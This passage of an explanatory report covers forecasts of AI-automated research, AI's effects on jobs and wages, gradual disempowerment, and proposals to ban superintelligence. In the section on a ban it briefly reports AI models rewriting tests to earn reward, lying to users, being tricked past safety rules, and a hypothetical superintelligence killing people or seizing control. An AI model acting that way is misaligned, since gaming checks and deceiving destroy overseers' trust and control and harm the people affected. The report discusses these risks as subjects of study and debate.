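| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
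| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date because it allows for further automation along the way. When the group also required its runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. The group published quickly because it thought the matter urgent. It warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions.

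The dates are less independent than they look, because most of the methods draw on about a year of evidence from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff overrate their AI, or if its tests overstate its models' abilities, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason. In informal votes on the company's internal chat, employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these votes as very weak evidence.

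METR's estimate also depends on how it is calculated. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative methods, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Two possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's older scores understated its models' abilities, and that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do. METR also thought progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

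Anthropic's staff told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's co-founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). One of them, as he summarised it, was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the visit and it had little confidence in this conclusion.

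### Whether the loop speeds up or fades

Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that he now considers it much more likely that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow, with progress accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. An explosion depends on whether the feedback loop of AI improving AI is strong enough to accelerate progress with a fixed amount of computing power.

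Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that AI has taken over the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and better software takes six months to double the AI's research capacity for the first time. Each doubling adds capacity for finding the next improvements, but also uses up the easiest ones. Ten doublings would multiply capacity a thousandfold. They would take about 27 months if the added capacity matters more and each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, but 13 years if the shortage of easy improvements matters more and each doubling takes 20% longer.

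A small difference in the strength of the loop therefore changes the date of superintelligence enormously. METR's measurement does not settle which case applies, because people still directed the research and the company's computing power was still growing during the period it covers.

Before most of this evidence existed, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration in AI progress was. They defined this as a two-year period before 2029 with as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, counting both extra computing power and better algorithms. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%.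 Eighteen people are too few to represent either profession, but their answers show that a forecaster can expect AI to do excellent research and still doubt that progress will triple.

### Reasons to expect later dates

Computing power is the most concrete limit on the loop. A company can copy an AI researcher in minutes, but it needs more chips to run more experiments, and new chip factories and power supplies take years to build. In METR's pilot, experts and superforecasters agreed that the growth of physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much. They thought improvements made to models after their initial training were more likely to speed up.

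The evidence from Anthropic weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration there, so a company can go roughly twice as fast without such growth. Going ten times as fast might still require it, because the number of experiments needed for each new idea would start to matter more.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technologist and writer Ramez Naam, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas most work is messier. Naam examined data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and found that the models managed much shorter tasks than METR's figures or *AI 2027* would suggest. The length of OpenAI's internal tasks that models could complete with 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either extrapolation implied.

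Naam thinks that the gap is widening every month. Redwood Research's post also finds a gap between METR's tasks and AI companies' ordinary work, but only by a factor of two or three, and it did not seem to be growing rapidly. Naam compares real work with extrapolations, while Redwood compares it with METR's test results, so the two gaps are not quite the same. If AI continues to improve on tests while the horizon for ordinary work stays nearly flat, that would support Naam's view. However, the most important omission in his data is Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures and is where METR found the acceleration.

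AI models also learn poorly on the job. A new employee may be of little use in her first week but very useful after six months, because she remembers her mistakes and picks up how the office works. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for more than a year that models lack this ability and are less productive as a result. He does not think this weakness will hold them back for long. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) gives his forecast of superintelligence by 2030.

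Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, is among the best-known advocates of later dates, and once argued publicly that AGI was several decades away. He debated Kokotajlo in late November. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Both thought the difference between their probabilities was not huge, and that a 20% chance was enough to require a serious plan.

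Erdil also made predictions that anybody will be able to check. He expects that by the end of 2027 there will be AI that can beat any game on Steam, the online video game shop, and AI that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by the same date.

### The forecasters' record

Early predictions of when superhuman AI would arrive have a poor record. In 1993, Vernor Vinge predicted that the technology to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023. Forecasts over a single year are easier to score and have been more accurate.

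The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025 in which 421 people forecast how AI would do over 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (a human expert's baseline is 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
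| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

They did well on most of the tests but underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure for OpenAI. But Epoch AI calculated that, even from the right starting figure, growth of two to three times a year would have brought their forecast to only about $19 billion.

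Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence about whose dates are right, for two reasons. First, 90 per cent of all respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so the "late" group consisted mostly of people whose dates would seem early to most AI researchers. Second, people who agree about next year's test scores can disagree about what those scores imply. Erdil's dates were later than Lifland's partly because Erdil considered benchmarks a weaker measure of progress towards AGI. Cotra finished third in the survey, which shows skill at forecasting a year ahead but doesn't show that any date she has given for transformative AI is right.

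*AI 2027* has also been graded by its own writers, who at one point estimated that progress was going at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that this average overstated the scenario's accuracy because it relied on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the writers' own estimate, AI had sped up research by only 17% of the amount they had predicted. One of them replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. In August 2026 the group still judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, but in November it judged that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

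A swing this large in three months is a good reason not to rely on the exact dates. The group's last large surprise was that AI sped up research more than expected, so the swing doesn't show that the dates are too early. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also underestimated the speedup, expecting AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Redwood's post on easily checked tasks reports a similar error. AI's horizon on such tasks was expected to be about four times as long as on METR's, but it was around twenty times as long. Mowshowitz thought that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly that their research was accelerating.

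Anthropic made the forecast with the earliest date. It predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning roughly AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction but judges it unlikely to come true. It also says it would have been better if Anthropic had added intermediate predictions that outsiders could check.

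## What safety researchers expect to happen to human work

The "powerful AI" that Anthropic predicted for early 2027 would have no physical body. Many safety researchers therefore expect automation to arrive in roughly this order: AI research, other computer work, then physical work.

### Why robots may come last

AI companies have good reasons to automate their own research before anyone else's work. Their staff already know the job, a computer can check much of the code, and each improvement helps produce the next. The resulting systems then need few changes to do other work on a computer.

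Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and political power, expect AI to replace workers in large firms from the most junior up. They imagine a system released in 2030 that outperforms a junior analyst for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. Most firms would at first hire fewer juniors rather than sack all their analysts at once, because the early versions would have faults and mass layoffs look bad. Layoffs would follow, perhaps when a recession gave managers a reason to cut costs, and would eventually reach the managers themselves. At the last stage, which Drago and Laine call their most speculative, some firms would have no human employees. Software engineers would be replaced early, while regulation, unions or clients who pay for prestige would protect other workers for longer.

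Physical work is harder to automate, partly because seeing, moving and handling objects often take far more computation than logic and mathematics, even though they feel effortless to people. This pattern is called Moravec's paradox. A robot barber, for example, would have to judge how wet hair will fall when it dries and keep its scissors away from the ear of a child who won't sit still. Somebody would also have to build, deliver and repair every robot, and where wages are low, the robot may cost more than the worker for a long time.

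The delay in automating physical jobs could still be short, because AI that can do AI research could probably do robotics research too. One Summit respondent expected physical jobs to take only one to three years longer. Factories would then be the main limit.

Economists who model automation often tie its pace to computing power. In *GATE* (2025), one such model, the share of tasks that AI can do rises smoothly as computing power grows. AI would then take over human work a few tasks at a time.

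### Tasks automated and jobs lost

People who warn about AI and work often confuse what AI will be able to do with how many people will lose their jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

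In June 2025, on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace people in routine intellectual work and suggested plumbing as a career. His niece answers letters of complaint to a health service. A letter that used to take her 25 minutes now takes five, so he reasoned that the service needs a fifth as many people to do her job. This follows only if the number of complaints stays the same. Hinton thought medical care was different because patients might want five times as much of it if doctors became five times as efficient.

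Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that better technology can first create jobs and then eliminate them. If the only paintbrush were as thin as a hair, painting a house would take so long that almost nobody would pay for it. Wider brushes make painting affordable and create jobs for painters. But once one person with a team of robots can paint a house in an hour, a handful of painters can paint all the houses.

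In September 2025, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave the far more extreme figure of 99% unemployment within about five years. He also said that people often don't use a technology that exists, and gave the example of video phones, which were around for decades before most people had one. His 99% is therefore closer to a claim about which jobs machines could do than to a forecast of actual unemployment in 2030.

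In May 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could wipe out about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). He also said that unemployment could reach 10–20%. The forecast can be checked in 2030, but because he said "could", it would not be strictly wrong if the job losses didn't happen.

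The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, said that AI might automate a very wide range of tasks and that many people could lose their current jobs. It added that many economists expected new jobs to offset some or all of the losses.

### The wage argument

Safety researchers worry about falling pay as well as lost jobs, because people can keep working while their pay collapses. Suppose an AI system can do an hour of a translator's work for $2. A customer who is happy with the result won't pay a person much more than $2 for the same work. The translator can look for work that AI can't do, such as cutting hair, but so can every other translator, book-keeper and programmer, and barbers' pay will fall as more people become barbers.

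But until machines can do everything, automation may raise wages. In a simple example, a product needs ten tasks that each take a person an hour. Workers earn $30 an hour and the product sells for $300. Machines then learn the tasks one by one and do each for $2.

| Tasks done by machines | Cost of the machines | Hours of human work left | Most the maker could pay per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
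| 0 | $0 | 10 | $30 |
| 5 | $10 | 5 | $58 |
| 9 | $18 | 1 | $282 |
| 10 | $20 | 0 | $2 |

An hour of the worker's time becomes more valuable as machines take over the other tasks, then loses nearly all its value when they can do the last one. The rise would be smaller in practice, because rival makers would cut the price below $300. Wages could also fall before machines could do the tenth task. With nine tasks automated, each product needs a tenth of the human work, so some workers have to compete for jobs elsewhere unless people buy ten times as many products.

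In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled how automation affects wages across a whole economy and found that wages first rise and then fall as it advances. In a simplified version of their simulations, wages collapse before machines can do every task. The result depends on how hard the hardest tasks are. If there is a limit to the difficulty of human work, as there would be if the brain's computing ability is finite, machines can reach that limit in a finite time. In another scenario, machines remain unable to do a small share of tasks, and wages fall sharply but later recover.

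A worker can find a job even if someone else is better at everything, because the better worker's time has more valuable uses. People who doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment often appeal to this principle, called comparative advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that the job will pay enough to live on. Suppose that an AI system can either prepare ten sets of accounts in an hour or spend the hour on drug research, and that a book-keeper can prepare one set in an hour. While such systems are scarce, drug companies might pay $200 an hour to rent one. A set of accounts by AI would then cost $20, so the book-keeper could charge $20 an hour. If chips become so plentiful that the rent falls to $2, she can charge only 20 cents an hour, which is too little to live on, even though her comparative advantage hasn't changed.

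Scarce computing power would protect wages for as long as the scarcity lasted. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) summarises a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge on the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a person's work. Restrepo assumes that every type of task costs the same to automate. In the paper's version, which drops that assumption, people can go on doing physical work for a very long time if it is costly enough to automate, and permanently if there is also a limit to computing power.

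In Restrepo's model, workers' share of national income approaches zero, but their total pay need not fall. American workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. If the economy grew a hundredfold and their share fell to 1%, their total pay would still be two thirds higher than it is now. They would be richer than today's workers but would own or earn almost nothing compared with the people who owned the machines.

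Drago and Laine quote a forecast by Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the automation company Mechanize. He estimated about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. Wages could fall that far because an AI system can work for the cost of its chips and electricity, which may be less than a person needs for food and housing. A growing share of income could also go to landowners, because the supply of land is fixed.

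Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, accepts that cheaper goods could in principle make up for lower wages, but doubts that this would work as neatly as optimists suggest. The standard of living of a coal miner in 1900 would be cheap to provide today, but nobody sells it, because the goods on offer have become better and more expensive.

Some customers will want a human barber however good the robots are, but how much they can pay depends on their incomes, and most people's income comes from work. If they received dividends or state payments instead, barbers might do well. Drago and Laine apply the same reasoning to teachers. Parents may still want a human teacher for their children, but a government that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to pay for one.

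### From lost work to lost influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that if machines did the work and the state supported everyone comfortably from the proceeds, the arrangement would be unlikely to last. They think governments and markets serve people fairly well today largely because they need people. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, run its offices and serve in its army. Companies need workers, and they make what those workers want to buy with their wages. If AI did all the work, AI companies would pay the taxes and AI could run the offices and the army, so a government would lose little by ignoring its citizens.

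This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A firm that kept its human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that kept human officers might fear a neighbour whose army made decisions faster. Kulveit and colleagues see two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but have little say in what the economy produces. In the other, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. The researchers describe this as a possible route to human extinction and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

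Redistribution could even weaken people's position. A citizen who pays tax has something the government wants, but if the government pays her instead, it can threaten to stop.

Drago and Laine reach similar conclusions by comparing AI with oil. Many countries that depend on oil or minerals neglect their people, because educating them would add little to the state's income. This pattern is known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that a similar curse had begun with AI if rich countries came to depend on AI companies for revenue as Saudi Arabia depends on oil. In 2022, Saudi Arabia got about 75% of its government revenue from oil, while taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

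The weakest step in both works is the inference that people who lose their work will also lose their influence. Retired people do little paid work and can't usefully go on strike, yet governments in rich democracies are reluctant to cut pensions because retired people vote. Drago and Laine recognise votes as a source of power, but their argument succeeds only if votes also lose their force once nobody needs the voters' labour.

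Oil states provide mixed evidence on whether rulers look after people whose taxes they don't need. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, and most people stayed extremely poor. Such rulers may therefore still look after their people. But Omanis didn't gain power as their health improved, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence.

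Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and it has kept both its democracy and its welfare state. Its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite research which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. By that standard, many of the countries likely to adopt AI first would have a good chance of staying democratic.

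However, Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its police and army, and they could refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that used obedient machines instead would not face that risk. Norway's example is therefore more reassuring about states that no longer need their people's money than about those that no longer need their obedience.

Leicht takes a middle view. He thinks habits and laws would protect people for some years after full automation, but would then wear away. He argues that economic power isn't all that matters, because welfare spending kept growing even as armies became smaller and more technical and ordinary people became less of a threat. But taxpayers support welfare partly because they might need it themselves, and the few people who still had economic power after full automation wouldn't have that worry. He cites America's cuts to foreign aid as evidence that rich countries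 will cut even small payments to people who can't force them to pay. By the time people noticed the decline, they might be unable to reverse it. Leicht doubts that AI is heading for full automation at all, but he would support slowing the process if it moved faster than institutions could cope with.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their power. For much of that time, people could still vote and many could still strike, so they could try to slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and that countries would be afraid to fall behind. Both have happened with earlier technologies, but governments have also restricted profitable industries, such as tobacco, after long campaigns.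 A gradual loss of influence is plausible but much less certain than the fall in wages that is supposed to cause it.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against the view that AI will rapidly replace people. *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the economy enormously but over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and firms and laws have to adapt. Factories, for example, gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came only when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took decades.

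Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest in fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine. They also expect that people will keep control of AI and that much of their work will become telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. Many manual workers went through a similar change in the industrial revolution, from doing a task to minding a machine that did it.

Drago and Laine reply that AI differs from earlier tools because it can use itself. A firm that bought laptops still needed analysts to work on them, but it can give an AI system an instruction in plain English. This could shorten the process of learning and reorganisation, though it wouldn't remove legal liability or make a hospital trust an unreliable system. The two sides also disagree about supervision. If people always remain better than AI at checking its work, there will be well-paid jobs doing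 that, but the wage argument applies to supervisors too if AI becomes cheaper and better at supervising.

Most economists expect something closer to slow automation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents chose among scenarios for 2030. In the "moderate" scenario, AI can do five-day coding tasks and robots can do basic household tasks. In the "rapid" scenario, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and factory work faster than people.

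Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%. Their total of 61% was close to the AI specialists' 62%, so the two groups hardly disagreed about the technology. Yet *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the working paper on the survey, reports that the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, a little above the usual official and private forecasts of about 2%. The economists said that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity, that power stations and data centres take years to build, and that an ageing population and trade wars would hold growth back.

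The survey also asked what would happen to the labour force, meaning people who have a job or are looking for one. In 2025, 62.6% of American adults were in the labour force.

| | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation if AI progress is rapid | 59.1% | 55% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% if AI progress is rapid | 75% | 80% |
| Congressional Budget Office projection of participation | – | 62.2% |

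Economists expected AI to cause about half of the fall to 55%, a loss equivalent to ten million jobs. That is large, but far smaller than the loss safety researchers expect from such machines. Slow adoption could explain the forecast for 2030, but it explains the one for 2050 less well, because robots that beat people at nearly all factory work would by then have been available for twenty years. The economists were unsure, with an 80% range for 2050 of 45.5% to 61%.

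Participation is also a poor measure of the harm safety researchers have in mind, because the book-keeper who earns 20 cents an hour still counts as part of the labour force.

According to the survey's organisers, experts disagreed about jobs and growth mainly because they had different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how soon it would arrive. The remedies people favour reflect this. Among the economists, 72% supported retraining for workers who lose jobs to AI, and only 37% supported a universal basic income. Retraining makes sense if there will be other jobs to train for, but someone who expects machines to do every task more cheaply than people would see little point in it.

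### Employment so far

By December 2026 AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, but the unemployment rate was the lowest since January 2025. Hotels, restaurants, bars and transport companies made most of the cuts. Spending on AI was creating manual jobs, and factories and construction firms hired 21,000 people between them.

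Unemployment fell partly because 178,000 people left the labour force. Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026) gives a participation rate of 61.8%, down from the survey's 62.6% for 2025. If that fall continued, participation would drop about as fast as economists expected under rapid AI progress. But retirements and Donald Trump's immigration restrictions, which have little to do with AI, have also reduced the labour force. Hourly pay rose 3% in the year to November while prices were rising by 3.8% a year, so the average worker could buy slightly less. Under the wage argument, real wages would eventually fall, but inflation alone can also lower them.

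Hiring for office jobs shows clearer signs of change. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers whose figures they used calculated that there were 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. They said that firms were cutting back mainly by not hiring people rather than by sacking them, which is how Drago and Laine expected automation to begin. The researchers also thought that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might explain part of the gap.

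Young workers have attracted the most attention. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied records from ADP, America's largest payroll software company. By September 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while experienced workers' employment was stable. According to Newsit's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report on their later update, the gap had reached 19% by June 2026. The gap was widest where firms used AI to replace people's work rather than help them with it.

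The 19% is a gap between young people in some occupations and young people in others. It does not mean that AI has destroyed almost a fifth of entry-level office jobs, so it can't be compared directly with Amodei's 50%. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before AI chatbots were widely used.

Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for the same effect in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* and did not find it. They found that graduates' unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026, relative either to earlier summers or to older graduates and young people without degrees. Both results could be right, because a graduate who would have been a junior programmer but now works in a café adds to the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured without being unemployed.

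Realtid's *Unga slås ut på arbetsmarknaden*, a Swedish article on the American debate, cites the economist Ernie Tedeschi, who found that since June 2023 unemployment had risen most among young people in jobs with little exposure to AI, such as construction workers and personal trainers. A general reluctance to hire would explain this better than AI does, because employers who are nervous about tariffs or a recession cut back first on beginners, who take time to become useful.

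Researchers at the Federal Reserve Banks of St. Louis and New York explained youth unemployment differently, according to Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds*. The St. Louis researchers attributed about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. The New York researchers pointed to remote work, since firms don't like to train beginners they rarely meet. The St. Louis figure is based on the skills employers ask for in job advertisements, so it doesn't show that AI was doing the work of the people they didn't hire.

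A similar pattern appears in South Korea as in the United States. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports that South Korea's central bank found employment of people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 94% of the losses in industries highly exposed to AI. Those industries added 173,000 workers in their fifties over the same period. These figures are consistent with AI replacing beginners but not experienced workers, though they may have other causes.

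Some firms are cutting senior staff rather than junior staff. Ryan Close, who runs a Chicago company that makes home cocktail machines, told the Associated Press that AI tools now handle much of what his senior staff used to do. Senior executives have fallen from half of his workforce to a tenth in five years, and he hires juniors to manage the tools.

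## The view that superintelligence should not be built until it is shown to be safe

Some safety researchers want governments to impose at least a temporary ban on AI that could do all human work. Their main reason is the risk of human extinction, but they also mention job losses in nearly all their proposals.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the starkest case for this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone on Earth (quoted in The Decoder). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for MIRI, contains a draft treaty based on a similar argument.

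### The argument for a ban

The argument has five premises:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed within a few years.
2. Nobody knows how to give an AI system the goals its makers intend and be sure that it has them.
3. A superintelligence with other goals would probably be able to kill everyone or take control from humanity for good, and would have reasons to do so.
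4. Humanity could not recover from this and try again.
5. If one company or country stops alone, another will overtake it.

The conclusion is that governments should jointly forbid anyone to build superintelligence until the second premise is no longer true.

That premise rests on how developers make AI. Engineers run a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers until the system scores well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can edit those numbers by hand to give the system a particular goal. Training also rewards what developers measure, which may differ from what they want. For example, a model rewarded whenever a program passes its tests can learn to rewrite the tests. Scher and colleagues point out that current models still cheat and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts, and that users can easily trick them into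 breaking their safety rules. If developers can't solve these problems, they are unlikely to solve the much harder problem of controlling a superintelligence.

As for the third premise, a superintelligence might kill people deliberately, to stop them building a rival AI. It might also kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else, as people kill frogs when they drain a marsh to build houses.

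A review in Lawfare says the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book's case a chain of thought experiments and unexamined premises.

Scher and colleagues rely less on certainty. They say that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a ban, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This claim is much easier to defend than the one in the book's title. But the 10% is also a judgement, and most AI researchers in the survey they cite put the risk lower. Only 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at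 every task.

### What would end a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. No leading company paused. PauseAI, founded the same year, wants an international treaty to impose a pause with no fixed end date.

The institute's executive director, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, made a more detailed proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the most dangerous systems combine high autonomy, broad generality and great intelligence. He would allow powerful "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of these, such as a self-driving car, which acts by itself but can only drive. Companies that built systems with all three would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful. He would also cap computing power to prevent superintelligence.

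On 22 October 2025 the institute published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 70,000 signatures. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would have to happen before it ended |
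|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months pass. After that, developers build powerful systems only if they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable |
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general AI systems | People know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
| Aguirre | Training with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, or running at more than 10²⁰ a second | Countries agree to raise the caps, for example because developers can prove that a system is safe |
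| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | Scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and the public strongly supports it |
| Scher and colleagues | Training with more than 10²⁴ operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Possibly years of success in alignment research, consensus that its methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious project under global monitoring |

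The two numerical limits on training differ by a factor of a thousand. No model had reached Aguirre's limit when he proposed it. MIRI's is lower than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, so developers could not train another model on that scale, though people could keep using the models they already had.

MIRI's treaty also restricts research, because better methods would gradually make any limit on computing power useless. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in just over six years a model trained at MIRI's limit would be as capable as one trained at Aguirre's limit today. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way to make a long ban work.

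The Statement's conditions are vaguer. It doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus or which countries' publics must agree, and its signatories disagree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal call for a global ban. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed, takes it to forbid any action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. On his reading, how much the Statement forbids depends on timelines. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2050 could sign it and still let today's companies continue their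 work, but someone who expects it next year would have to support stopping them now.

Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asks how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it. According to the Marketing AI Institute, his reasoning implies that a ban would need an official body to develop the technology it forbids. Scher and colleagues partly accept this, since their conditions include a globally monitored project. But they warn that the hardest alignment problems may appear only in systems so powerful that people could not recover from a failure. If so, years of success with weaker AI would be weak evidence that superintelligence is safe, and scientists might never reach the consensus needed to end the ban.

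### Jobs in the case for a ban

The 2023 letter asked, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" It didn't answer, but said that unelected technology leaders should not decide.

The Statement's introduction lists "human economic obsolescence" first among its concerns, ahead of extinction, but the demand doesn't mention work. The demand would therefore permit a superintelligence that took every job, provided scientists agreed that it was safe and the public wanted it. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might also require a solution to unemployment before lifting the restrictions. They hope that people who worry about unemployment will support a halt even if they don't fear a misaligned AI.

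Work matters most in Aguirre's argument. He thinks companies want AGI because it can replace workers one for one, whereas weaker AI mostly makes workers more productive. An accountant is unlikely to spend thousands of dollars a year on software that helps her work faster, but her employer might spend that much to replace her.

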